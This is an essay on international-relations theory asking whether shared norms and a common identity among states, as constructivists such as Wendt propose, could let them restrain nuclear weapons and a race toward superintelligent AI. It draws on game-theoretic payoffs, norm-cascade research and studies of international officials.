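# Shared values among states as a way to control nuclear weapons and AI

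## The problem and the constructivist answer

In the study of international relations, constructivists hold that shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear. Some conclude that states could come to share norms (standards of proper behaviour) and a common identity so fully that they would act as one political body, even with no government above them. If that happened across the whole world, no state would have a rival to arm against. States might then give up nuclear weapons, or hold back from a dangerous form of artificial intelligence, without anyone forcing them.

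The problem is anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority above states can enforce rules on them. States can still sign treaties, trade and live in peace for long periods under anarchy, but they have no guarantee that any of this will last. A state whose neighbour breaks an arms treaty cannot rely on a court to enforce it, as a person could with a broken contract, so it has to fall back on its own strength or its allies.

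The security dilemma can hurt even states that want nothing from each other. One state arms to defend itself, and others become afraid and arm too. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* points out that cooperating can benefit a state if the other side does too, but may bring disaster if it does not. States arm because they know this risk.

Suppose that states A and B can each build a new weapon or hold back. Each values mutual restraint at 4, being the only owner at 3 (since the weapon is expensive and dangerous to keep), a race in which both build at 2, and being the only one without the weapon at 0. Both would gladly accept a ban, but A cannot see into B's laboratories. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above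 two-thirds. If each state is only 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back, both build and end up with 2 instead of 4. If being the only one without the weapon is worth −20 instead of 0, A needs to be about 96 per cent sure that B will hold back.

The problem is harder if A would rather own the weapon alone than share in restraint (5 in place of 3). A then builds it whatever it expects B to do, a situation game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even here, Jervis found that states can cooperate if they deal with each other over time. Cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual restraint brings large benefits, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

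Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the same trap forming between the United States and China over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A country that races for it may lose to the other, start a war, or build an AI that nobody can control, in which case both countries lose. In their judgement, China does not yet seem bent on such a race, but American efforts to win one could provoke China into joining.

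*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the analyst Paul Scharre does not consider this an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count like missiles, and that military spending on it has not grown at the abnormal rates that mark real arms races. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma, which is enough to create the problem described here because it requires only that A and B fear each other.

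### Six answers to the nuclear danger

People have been proposing solutions since 1945. Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) sorts them into six kinds. He calls the four that would keep the system of sovereign states reformist and the two that would replace it radical.

The official policy of the major nuclear states is managed deterrence. They keep their arsenals, agree on modest limits, avoid weapons that would tempt either side to strike first, and try to stop other states from getting the bomb. Craig considers this the most conservative answer, because its supporters see any large change as the greatest danger. Advocates of nuclear primacy instead want to escape mutual vulnerability. They believe that a state with good enough intelligence about the enemy's weapons and good enough missile defences could fight and win a limited nuclear war. Only the United States could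 currently try this. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist of the last century, thought nuclear deterrence was so nearly perfect that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war, so he considered efforts to stop the spread of the bomb misguided.

The remaining reformist answer is to change norms, and Craig places the constructivists here. Nuclear weapons are inanimate objects that nobody has to use. If leaders and peoples came to see their use as abhorrent and absurd, much as people came to see slavery, the danger could fade even if the weapons and the states remained.

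Craig belongs with the radicals. Like Albert Einstein, the realist Hans Morgenthau and the constructivist Alexander Wendt, he holds that only a world state can solve the problem permanently. It would have to take possession of every nuclear weapon and stop anyone from building more. Daniel Deudney, the other radical, fears that such a state might become tyrannical and that its victims would have no other country to flee to. He proposes a republican order in which strong arms-control institutions bind states to restrain one another, and power is divided so that no centre can seize it. He argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it could do without the armed apparatus that makes ordinary states dangerous to their own people. Craig replies that illiberal nuclear powers would see this arrangement as American dominance and refuse to join.

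In a footnote, Craig admits that the constructivist answer might also count as radical, since it aims to make anarchy obsolete. But it doesn't replace anarchy with a new political order. If people are free to decide that nuclear weapons are barbaric, they can also change their minds later.

A worldwide "we" would require more than the changed norms Craig describes. A and B could both come to loathe a weapon but still fear each other, and each would still wonder what the other was hiding. To form a "we", they would have to stop seeing each other as possible enemies. The idea is therefore closer to a world state than Craig's table of answers suggests, because its supporters want the unity of a world state without its monopoly of force.

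### Realists, liberals and constructivists

The main schools of international relations differ over which parts of the example can change. Realists think very little can. Under anarchy, each state must look after its own survival, and no state can be certain what another intends, now or in twenty years. As a doctoral student in the field explains in *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, realists also expect states to worry about relative gains, so a state will consider both whether a treaty helps it and whether the treaty helps the other side more.

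Liberals accept that states are self-interested but think institutions can change the payoffs. States that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating. They can also link issues, so that a government that breaks an arms limit faces tariffs. Many liberals add that trade makes war costly and that democracies seldom fight one another. None of these mechanisms requires states to like each other.

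Constructivists ask where the payoffs came from. In *What Makes the World Hang Together*, Ruggie (1998) distinguishes bombs and bullets, which exist whatever anyone thinks, from "social facts" such as money and sovereignty, which exist only because people agree that they do. Constructivists consider enmity a social fact too. In *When "Old" Constructivism Was New*, Finnemore and Wendt (2024) repeat the standard example that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones. Wendt also argues that anarchy itself can be a world of enemies, rivals or friends.

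The famous British example shows that the number of warheads a state has does not explain how much other states fear it, but it does not establish shared identity as the cause. A realist can say that Britain and the United States have had the same adversaries for a century, and a liberal can say that both are democracies that do a great deal of business with each other. Shared identity has to be tested against these alternative explanations.

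### From explaining the world to changing it

Constructivism, as described so far, does not promise peace. Ruggie describes it as an approach to empirical research, and Finnemore and Wendt write that it has "no clear normative agenda". They compare it to rational choice theory, which also yields no claims about politics until someone specifies the actors and what they believe. A constructivist can use the tools for studying how two peoples made peace to study how two others learned to hate each other. Many do, and they hold no particular hope for a world community. Finnemore says she just wants to make sense of a weird world.

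Still, some constructivists reasoned that if states had made the international system, they could also make a different one. Christopher Ford, then a senior arms-control official in the US State Department, traced this reasoning in *To Tango Alone* (2020). Nicholas Onuf, who brought the word constructivism into the field in 1989, suggested that people might one day move beyond the nation. Wendt wrote of "steering" the evolution of international society by designing its institutions. Ford argues that Western governments acted on a crude version of such ideas after the Cold War ended. He calls it pseudo-constructivism, and his main example is President Obama's belief that American cuts in nuclear weapons would lead others to follow.

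Ford was serving an administration that had made great-power competition its theme, and his evidence is mostly that the policies resemble the theories. He concedes that many of the officials may never have heard of constructivism. Still, he draws a good distinction. He accepts that threats are partly social, and that the American arsenal fell to about 13 per cent of its Cold War peak because relations with Moscow had changed. But he denies that governments can produce such a change at will, much as people create languages but have not got the world to adopt Esperanto.

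Wendt later went beyond the idea of steering and argued that a world state is inevitable. Some of the objections came from constructivists. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argued that very little apart from death lies beyond human will and social construction, so a theory built on human choice should not be used to predict where history must end.

### The claim as a chain

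The hopeful version of constructivism has five steps. States deal with one another often, through trade, diplomacy and common institutions (contact). Through these dealings they come to accept the same standards of conduct and follow them because they think them right (shared norms). In time they begin to count each other as "we" (shared identity). They then trust each other's character and do not need constant inspection (thick trust). This trust lets them put a dangerous technology under joint control, or leave it unbuilt, without any of them keeping a secret stock in case the others cheat.

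Each step needs its own evidence, because one can occur without the others. Trading partners have gone to war, and enemies have shared a norm against poison gas. Even if each of the four steps after contact had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24 per cent. States can also reach arms control in other ways. Washington and Moscow had little sense of being a "we" during the Cold War, but they limited their missiles by relying on inspection and self-interest.

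A thin society of states may be enough for the early links in the chain. Its members share little beyond rules of coexistence, such as keeping treaties, respecting borders and not harming envoys. The later links seem to need a thick society, whose members also share many deeply held values and loyalties.

The two words have a mixed ancestry, and writers do not always mean the same thing by them. Part of the idea comes from the English School, a group of theorists that includes Hedley Bull. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains, that states under anarchy already form a society with norms, though one without a ruler. That is roughly what thin society means here. The classical realist Reinhold Niebuhr supplied a warning about its limits. He thought that a world federation would need far more social cohesion than he could see in the middle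 of the twentieth century, and that a world government without it would have to rule by authoritarian means. In the moral theory of the philosopher Michael Walzer, thin morality is the short list of demands that people nearly everywhere recognize, and thick morality is the full code of a particular community. (Finnemore and Wendt use the same pair of words for varieties of constructivism, which is a different matter.)

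Walzer's usage raises an objection to the idea of a thick world society. If thick values belong to particular communities, such a society seems either a contradiction or the victory of one community over the rest. Walzer argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with a degree of separation that a global state would not allow. He was writing against centralized government, but a world in which everyone had to share the same deep values might leave these groups no more room than a global state would.

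### A test for acting as one

The phrase "acting as one political body" is vague, but *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) offers a way to make it testable by listing three changes that a world state would require.

The first is a universal security community, in which states no longer routinely see each other as physical threats and instead expect to settle their disputes peacefully. The second is universal collective security. States will still occasionally commit "crimes", and when one does, the others treat a threat to one as a threat to all. The third is a common authority that the world accepts as legitimate and that has the power to make binding decisions about organized violence.

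For a dangerous technology, the test might have three parts. State A learns that state B has opened a large new laboratory and does not respond by preparing for war. When state C starts a forbidden programme aimed only at A, B helps to stop it. When the common authority rules that A must close a laboratory, A closes it, even though it voted against the ruling. States that do all of this are acting as one polity. Today's states fail all three parts, and Wendt himself says that a world state is some way off.

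People who place their hope in shared values among states disagree about whether a binding authority is also needed. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation in which states keep their sovereignty, so that each decides for itself whether to help the others. Deudney wants mutual restraint without hierarchy. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, looks to "common security", in which the great powers seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them. According to Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, liberals expect a union of states so closely intertwined that conflict becomes virtually impossible. Jebari and Adler consider such a union equivalent to a world state for reducing the risk of human extinction.

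That equivalence is drawn too quickly, at least for weapons that a single state could use to ruin everyone. But the gap is narrower than the phrase "world state" suggests. Wendt's version could leave culture, economic life and local politics alone, keep national armies and do without a single ruler. He thinks the European Union is already not far from meeting his conditions within its own region. He differs from the others over what happens when a great power loses the vote and still wants to build the weapon. Wendt's world state would require it to obey and allow the others to compel it, while Kant's federation would let it go its own way.

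## How states could come to share an identity

Alexander Wendt has offered the most detailed account of how states could move from shared norms to a shared identity. He began by rejecting the realist claim that anarchy, the lack of a ruler above states, forces them to fend for themselves. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) accepted that the states of his day mostly did have to fend for themselves, but he denied that anarchy was the cause. We cannot tell from anarchy alone whether two states will be friends or enemies, or whether either wants the other's land. In Wendt's view, states learned to fear each other from the way they treated each other.

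### The first encounter

Wendt imagines two actors, ego and alter, meeting for the first time. Both want to survive, and neither craves power or glory. Ego makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, waving its weapons or laying them down. Alter has to guess what the gesture means from how it looks and from what alter would have meant by it. Alter responds, ego interprets the response, and the exchange repeats until each has a settled idea of the other and of itself in relation to the other. If the early gestures were threatening, each comes to think it can rely only on itself for protection, and the arms it buys confirm the other's fears. If each showed concern for the other's safety, they can begin to see their security as shared.

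He illustrates this with a visit from aliens. If they arrive with a thousand spaceships and destroy New York, we will treat them as enemies. If they come with one ship and seem to say they come in peace, we will probably try to reassure them. We would be alert either way, but we would not have to assume an attack before they had done anything.

Realists answer that a state should assume the worst because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that no society could exist if people acted on the worst possibilities. They act on probabilities, and these depend on what others do. This is a good reply for ordinary disputes, but it is much weaker when the stakes are very high, because a state that reasons carefully from probabilities then behaves much like one that assumes the worst. In the earlier example, where being the only state without the weapon was worth −20, a 5 per cent chance of betrayal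 was enough to make state A build.

Aggressive states are a further difficulty. Wendt concedes that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", because the others must arm or be defeated. But he thinks it matters when the predator appears. If it appears soon after states first meet, they will at first defend themselves individually, and then together if they come to see it as a common threat. If they have already learned to distrust each other deeply, they will struggle to combine against it. If they already see an attack on one as an attack on all, they will defend the victim together and may win. Two anarchies with the same weapons could end up very different because of the order of events.

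### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt turned this story into a general theory in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). He describes three cultures of anarchy, each a set of shared ideas about violence. In a Hobbesian culture, states are enemies, and each believes that the others deny its right to exist and will fight it without limits. In a Lockean culture, they are rivals, who accept each other's right to exist but may still fight over borders. In a Kantian culture, they are friends, who never settle disputes by war or the threat of it and who defend one another against outsiders.

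Friendship between states is more than an alliance, because allies expect the alliance to end. An ally's army is useful today but might be dangerous in ten years, so each ally monitors the other's strength. Friends such as the United States and Canada may quarrel about fish or tariffs without either side monitoring the other's military as a possible threat.

A state can go along with any of these cultures because others force it to, because it benefits from doing so, or because it thinks the rules are legitimate. Wendt calls these the three degrees of internalization. The following table illustrates the nine possible combinations of degree and culture.

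| Why the state goes along | Enemies | Rivals | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | It would prefer peace but arms because others would attack it | It wants its neighbour's land but stronger states would drive it out | It would like to attack but fears nuclear retaliation |
| Self-interest | It conquers a weak neighbour before another power can | It respects the border because trade pays better than conquest | It defends its partners while the benefits exceed the costs |
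| Legitimacy | It finds the struggle glorious and needs an enemy to know what it stands for | It regards its neighbour's independence as a right | It counts an attack on its partner as an attack on itself |

Only at the degree of legitimacy does the culture change what a state wants, as opposed to what it does.

It is hard to tell from outside which degree a state has reached. Wendt uses the example of the United States not conquering the Bahamas. He concludes that American officials regard Bahamian independence as a right and would not even think of violating it. Coercion does not explain their restraint, since probably nobody could stop them. Self-interest might, because conquest would hurt America's reputation and the United States already gets most of the economic benefits without it. Wendt agrees that conquest is probably not worthwhile, but he doubts that anyone in Washington has ever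 done the calculation. He also points out that the United States once considered conquering Native Americans worthwhile, so something must have changed its view of what is worthwhile.

He may be correct, but we observe only that American troops stay at home. A government that had calculated that invading the Bahamas was not worthwhile would behave the same way as one that respected the Bahamas, until the calculation changed. Officials may also fail to mention an option because nobody has yet had a reason to want it. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, declined to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Decades of American restraint towards Danish territory had not shown that this option was unthinkable. Similarly, a long record of obeying a weapons ban does not show what a state would do if cheating became easy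 or profitable.

The table also separates the depth of a culture from its peacefulness. Wendt thinks many scholars are wrong to assume that states with more shared ideas will cooperate more, because two states can agree completely that they are enemies and that enemies ought to fight. They may even come to depend on being enemies. Armed forces and arms makers on each side gain from the threat posed by the other, and some people have suggested that the American and Soviet militaries had a common interest in keeping the Cold War going. Leaders can also use an enemy to unite their own people. Wendt more tentatively adds an idea from psychoanalysis, that a people may attack in an enemy what it cannot bear in itself.

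Such a relationship can last only if neither side can destroy the other. It is also very hard to leave, because states that have built their identity around the fight would lose part of that identity by ending it. States that fight only because others force them to would be glad of a way out. So constructivists who hope for peace have to show both that contact makes states share more ideas and that those ideas are friendly.

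### What identification would change

In his account of friendship, Wendt claims that states can learn to treat each other's security as part of their own. They may begin to cooperate for selfish reasons and, after cooperating for long enough, find that their interests have changed. He does not put numbers on this change, but the two states from the earlier example can illustrate it.

In the harder version of their problem, each state would rather own the weapon alone (5) than share in restraint (4). A race is still worth 2 to each, and being the only one without the weapon is worth 0. Each state therefore builds the weapon regardless of what it expects the other to do. Now suppose that A adds some fraction *w* of B's payoff to its own.

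- If B holds back, restraint is worth 4 + 4*w* to A and building is worth 5. Restraint is better once *w* is above one-quarter.
- If B builds, restraint is worth 5*w* to A and building is worth 2 + 2*w*. Restraint is better only once *w* is above two-thirds.

A modest amount of fellow feeling therefore removes A's wish to exploit B, but A still needs some confidence that B will hold back. A holds back regardless of what it expects B to do only when *w* is above two-thirds, because it then does not much mind B having the weapon, just as Americans worry little about British warheads.

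If being the only one without the weapon is worth −20, A should build when B does, even if A cares about B as much as itself (*w* = 1). Holding back gives −20 + 5, or −15, while building gives 4. The −20 assumes that B might use the weapon against A, which a real friend would not do. But A would have to know that B is a real friend, and it cannot learn that from its own warm feelings toward B. This uncertainty is the basis of the realist Dale Copeland's main objection to Wendt.

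Wendt expects states to identify with one another only partially. States answer to their own citizens, who want their needs met first, so even friendly states will argue about who pays for the common defence. He expects loyalties of different strengths, much as an American may identify first with the United States but also, to varying degrees, with a home state, Canada, the West and humanity.

### Four causes of a shared identity

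Wendt names four things that could move states from rivalry to friendship. One is interdependence, where each state's outcome depends on the other's choices. Another is common fate, where something threatens or benefits the states as a group. The third is homogeneity, where the states are alike, for instance in their form of government. The last is self-restraint.

*On Wendt's philosophy* (Suganami, 2002) describes Wendt's accounts of how states come to share an identity as hypothetical sketches that do not explain any particular change in history. They are still more specific than the idea that contact breeds friendship. For example, interdependence does more to create a "we" when states deal with each other often and someone describes their situation as a shared one. A few closely connected states might then form a core, with others gathering around it. Homogeneity helps states see each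 other as the same kind of thing, but the monarchies that went to war in 1914 were very much alike, and Wendt grants that homogeneity is not enough.

Unlike self-restraint, the other three factors give states reasons to draw together, but they can also expose states to exploitation. A country that depends on its neighbour for gas can be blackmailed by it, and a country that spends heavily against a common danger may find that others leave it to bear the cost. No government will lower its guard in these situations unless it expects the others not to take advantage, and their self-restraint makes that expectation reasonable. On its own, though, self-restraint gives states no reason to unite, and two countries can leave each other alone for a century without growing closer.

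In Suganami's account of the theory, a state could learn in three ways that others will restrain themselves. States may watch each other settle disputes peacefully until doing so becomes a habit. Democracies may recognize that other democracies are strongly disposed to settle disputes without force. Or a state may realize that its own hostility has helped cause another's, and limit its own freedom of action to prove that it has changed.

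Wendt's example of this last route is Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet leaders had long believed that capitalist and socialist states were bound to clash. In the 1980s they stopped agreeing on this, and Gorbachev's government began to examine how Soviet conduct had sustained Western fears. It then withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and accepted unequal cuts in its forces. Gorbachev also treated the West as if it were already a partner, in the hope that it would become one, a technique that sociologists call altercasting. The West still had to respond in kind, because a state that keeps making concessions without reward will be exploited and will stop making them.

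The example shows that a great power can bind itself without a world government telling it to, but it does not clearly show that a new idea of the self was the cause. Wendt himself lists the Soviet Union's failure to keep up with the West economically and militarily among the reasons for the change, and a realist would say that Moscow simply cut what it could not afford. The Soviet Union had also dissolved by the time his article appeared, so the example cannot show whether the new identity would have lasted.

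### Could a dangerous technology be a common fate?

Wendt mentions nuclear war and environmental collapse as lasting dangers that could threaten states as a group, but he treats them as forms of coercion that might make states cooperate against their will. To create a shared identity, such a danger would also have to change how governments think of themselves, so that officials in Washington and Beijing began asking what "we" should do about it. Suganami reports that Wendt expects this to take a good deal of "ideological labor" by experts and campaigners when a threat is not yet acute.

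An AI that nobody can control looks more like a common threat than nuclear weapons do. It would endanger both countries whichever of them built it, much as a hostile alien fleet would. A nuclear warhead has an owner, so a country that worries about nuclear war is mostly worrying about the other country. In an AI race, however, each country also fears that the other will build a powerful AI and keep control of it, and that fear makes them opponents. Whether this fear or the shared fear of losing control is stronger will depend partly on how likely each government thinks it is that anyone could control such a system. A government that is sure its own engineers could do so will see much less of a common fate.

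A common danger might also produce only an alliance. The United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany and were enemies within a few years of its defeat. A permanent danger would give states longer to develop a common identity, but they could spend that time arguing over who should bear the risks.

### Recognition

In his 2003 article on the world state, Wendt added a motive that the four causes lack. He argued that people and groups want others to recognize them as subjects in their own right, and that they will struggle for this recognition. He took the idea from Hegel, and in his account this struggle drives the world through five stages to a world state.

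Recognition can be thin or thick. A state has thin recognition when other states accept its legal standing as an independent member of the society of states. It has thick recognition when they respect what makes it distinctive, such as its religion, history or way of governing itself. Other states recognize Monaco in the thin sense, for example, whether or not they respect what makes it distinctive.

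According to one argument, mutual recognition can lead states to see themselves as a "we". A state's standing consists in how others treat it, so it cannot give itself standing. It can conquer others and force them to recognize it, but forced recognition is worth little and ends when the force does. Secure recognition has to come from states that are free to refuse it, and they will want the same in return. Each state then accepts limits on what it may do to the others, and each owes part of its status to the others' restraint. If they come to see this, they have a reason to care about the group that gives them their standing, and not only about themselves.

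Some evidence suggests that thin recognition matters. Wendt cites David Strang's finding that, since 1415, states that European powers recognized as sovereign have survived far more often than states they did not recognize. Singapore and Monaco flourish today although they are weaker, relative to the great powers, than the Aztecs and Incas were. Strength may explain part of this pattern, since Europeans had more reason to recognize states they could not easily conquer, but it cannot explain Monaco's survival.

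Still, states can survive alongside each other without sharing an identity. Even those that recognize each other's legal standing can be rivals and go to war, as European states did for centuries. Hegel thought that the struggle between individuals would end in a common state, but that states would remain separate after their own struggle, with war still legitimate. Wendt disagrees mainly because military technology has made war much more destructive. Much of the push towards a shared identity therefore comes from the fear of destruction, and states can respond to that fear with deterrence instead.

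Thick recognition, in which states respect one another's differences, would bring them closer. But it is in tension with another part of the theory, in which becoming more alike is progress because it helps states unite. European states long refused even thin recognition to many non-European states unless they organized their governments along European lines. Wendt observes that being capitalist and democratic increasingly counts in a similar way. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether China, if invited to join the "we", would be respected as it is or expected to change.

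Thick recognition is also different from thick trust, which makes constant checking unnecessary. An American president could sincerely honour China's civilization and political traditions and still want inspectors in its laboratories. Conversely, someone may trust a neighbour with the house keys while thinking the neighbour's religion absurd. Respect may remove a grievance that feeds hostility, but it doesn't reveal what the other side is hiding.

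### Can a friendly culture slide back?

Wendt believes that the longer states practise a culture, the more deeply they usually hold it, because they stop questioning their habits. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he argues that progress from enmity towards friendship is unlikely to be reversed, though he did not yet think it was inevitable. In his view, rivals will not become enemies again, and friends will not become rivals, unless a large shock comes from outside the culture, such as an invasion or a revolution within a member state. He argues that each new culture gives states rights they will not want to lose, and he compares states to voters, who have almost never lost the vote once they had it.

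The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but by the early twentieth century southern states had taken it away from most of them. These men still valued the vote, but other people had the power to remove it. Similarly, a strong state that breaks the peace mainly takes away its neighbour's right to safety, so valuing its own rights may not restrain it.

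Wendt's exception for shocks is also broad. He treats the wars of Napoleon and Hitler as temporary returns to enmity, brought on by revolutions inside a powerful state. If any change of regime that leads to conquest counts as an outside shock, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raises the same question. A defender of Wendt can fairly say that many other states punished Russia and armed Ukraine, as rivals who believe in sovereignty should. The wider culture may well survive one state's defection, but even a temporary lapse could be disastrous if a single state had a weapon that could ruin everyone.

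### Are states the sort of thing that can have an identity?

The theory treats states as if they could fear, learn and feel that they belong. In 1992 Wendt called the analogy with persons "merely suggestive", but by 1999 he was arguing that states really are actors with intentions. Suppose someone had said on 21 June 1941 that the German state intended to invade the Soviet Union the next day. They would have correctly predicted what millions of people were about to do. Wendt argues that if a concept lets us predict behaviour this well, it probably refers to something real. He thinks the concept of a state refers to a shared idea of the state, together with the rules that allow many people to act as one.

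Suganami rejects this argument, saying that treating the state as a person is a useful fiction. It was useful in June 1941 because a very effective organization was carrying out Hitler's decision, but not every state is so effective. Wendt also says that a man who refuses to pay his taxes because the state is only a fiction will soon suffer for it. Suganami replies that such a man is merely foolish, since a fiction has consequences when everyone else acts on it.

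Wendt and Suganami both think that states have effects because people believe in them and act accordingly, and Suganami finds Wendt's ideas about collective identity plausible enough to test against history. He is more troubled that Wendt says so little about unequal power and cultural diversity. But if the fiction view is right, "the United States identifies with Canada" must be shorthand for a claim about presidents, officials, soldiers and voters, who may not agree. Before giving up a weapon, a government would want to know which of these people on the other side share the identity, and whether they will still be in charge in ten years.

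Other critics accept the analogy between states and persons but doubt Wendt's account of what these persons are like. *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, published by E-International Relations, objects that his first encounter, which is supposed to come before all social relations, takes its two actors for granted. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that states are selfish by nature, citing social psychology experiments in which people who think of themselves as a group tend to favour it over outsiders.

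Wendt conceded to Mercer that states lean towards self-interest from the start and that they exist as organized bodies before they meet one another. But he pointed out that human beings have a similar bias and still form wider loyalties, so the bias does not show that states can never do so. He also thought it inconsistent for scholars to freely call states enemies but object when someone calls them friends.

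These replies leave open the possibility of a shared identity, but they do not show that dealings between states would create it. Wendt admitted in 1992 that he had set domestic politics aside, and that his approach would explain less if domestic politics shapes what states want more than their dealings with each other do. His main example, Gorbachev's reforms, began with a change of leadership in the Soviet Union.

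## How norms spread between states, and whether values are converging

Wendt's story of ego and alter explains how two states might come to trust or fear each other, but not how a standard of conduct reaches nearly two hundred governments. Many such standards began with private people who objected to something governments did. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found the organization that became the Red Cross. It promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and wounded soldiers in war.

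*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) draws on cases like Dunant's to describe the life cycle of a norm. A norm emerges when campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough governments do so, it cascades through the rest. States may eventually internalize it, so that they follow it almost automatically and nobody debates it any more, but many norms never reach this stage.

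### From a campaign to a habit

Campaigners for a new norm have to displace existing ones. Army commanders in Dunant's day treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and the Red Cross had to convince them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Suffragettes faced firm beliefs about women's proper role. Some chained themselves to fences, broke windows and refused to pay taxes, because they also wanted to change the existing standards of good behaviour.

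At first, governments adopt a new norm mainly because people at home demand it. Finnemore and Sikkink think this changes at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage is their main example. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention on women's rights in the United States, only twenty countries had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no such pressure.

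The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. France and Britain made mines, so their support for the treaty probably mattered more than support from a country that had none. The cascade went ahead even though the United States refused to join.

The one-third figure is only a rule of thumb. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict where a given norm would tip. Their two cases are also both successes, and any norm that nearly all states adopt must first pass one-third. A proper test would count the norms that reached a third and then stalled. It would also have to separate imitation from force, since Japanese women gained the vote in 1945 while American troops occupied the country.

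For a dangerous weapon, it also matters which states have joined. A third of the United Nations' 193 members is about 65 states, and a ban by 65 states that could never build the weapon might not make anyone much safer. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by calling a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it.

A government under no domestic pressure to join a norm cascade may still do so to gain legitimacy, because citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say about them. It may also want to show that it belongs, or its leaders may want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. Even Kenneth Waltz, the realist who welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, accepted that praise and ridicule make states behave more alike. But these motives work only on a government that cares what the group thinks, and one that takes pride in defying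 the group may welcome its disapproval.

Norms are easier to observe before they are internalized, because people stop mentioning them afterward. For example, American officials felt they had to explain why they still needed land mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that the officials recognized the new norm against them, since they would otherwise have had no need to explain.

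Harmful norms can spread in the same way. Many people once thought slavery and empire were proper, and those who promoted such norms considered them good.

### Five reasons for the same vote

Suppose a government official arrives at an arms-control forum opposed to inspections and votes for them two years later. Checkel's *Why Comply?* describes two rival ways to explain such a change. Rationalists look for threats, rewards and calculation, while constructivists look for learning and shared norms. Checkel wanted to connect the two approaches, and he and Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist, worked out several ways the official might have come to vote for inspections.

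The delegate from state A may have calculated that voting for inspections would help A get a trade deal. She may have copied other delegations because she was new and did not know how the forum worked. She may have taken on the role of a responsible delegate and done what such a delegate does, without weighing the downsides each time. She may have hated being the only one to object. Or someone may have persuaded her that inspections would make A safer.

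The vote is the same in all five cases, but only the persuaded official is likely to argue for inspections at home when no foreigners are listening. The others could change their behaviour as soon as the trade deal fell through or the forum closed. Calculation and role-playing may turn into belief over time, much as Wendt expected selfish cooperation to do, but researchers have to show that this has happened.

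Johnston looked for these processes among Chinese officials who worked on arms control and regional security between 1980 and 2000. China had little experience of such diplomacy when it joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and its diplomats learned partly by copying others. In 1996 China signed the ban on nuclear test explosions, although the ban would make it harder to improve its small arsenal. Johnston found no threat or bribe large enough to explain this and concluded that China did not want to stand alone against a popular treaty. He found stronger evidence of persuasion among officials who attended the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in Asia, some of whom began to defend multilateral security in debates at home.

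Johnston's study is especially relevant because China is a great power with nuclear weapons and no wish to join the West. However, the officials who seem to have changed their minds were mostly diplomats, who did not command the armed forces. The test ban is an example of what Johnston elsewhere called "public conformity without private acceptance". It is useful for a government to stop testing even if it does so to avoid embarrassment, but its rivals cannot infer that it has come to share their view of the weapon.

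### Does working together change people's minds?

If international organizations change beliefs anywhere, they should do so at the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, chooses its own staff, and requires them to put the Union's interest above their own country's. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed the Commission's most senior permanent officials in 1996 and 2002 and received 198 responses.

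These officials were more European in outlook than other people. About 42 per cent of EU citizens saw themselves only as nationals of their own country, compared with none of the officials who answered in 2002. But the Commission seemed to have done little to make them that way. On a seven-point scale of support for European over national authority, each extra year of service was associated with a rise of 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, a neutral official would take 71 years to become a mild supporter of European authority.

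Officials' backgrounds explained much more. Those from federal countries, where people are used to several levels of government, were more favourable, while those who had spent years in a national civil service were somewhat less so. Hooghe found a larger effect of service among the 78 officials who had joined before the age of thirty. Their support rose by 0.077 a year, so the same step would take them about 13 years. She points out that people with less experience are easier to influence. Few ministers and generals are in their twenties, which weakens the hope that summits will change their outlook.

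Hooghe mostly compared officials who had served for different lengths of time, which could mislead if those who disliked the Commission's aims left early. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, tried to follow the same people from 2008 to 2014. Because the surveys from those years were anonymous, they matched the answers by age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry. This gave them 165 officials who had almost certainly answered both times.

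Most of the 165 officials had changed very little, but departments differed. During those six years the Commission's leaders split or merged several departments, giving the staff little say. Officials in those departments moved 0.16 points, on a five-point scale, away from giving the Commission more power in Europe, while officials elsewhere moved 0.16 points towards it. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that international organizations do shape their staff's values, but that upheaval interrupts or even reverses the process.

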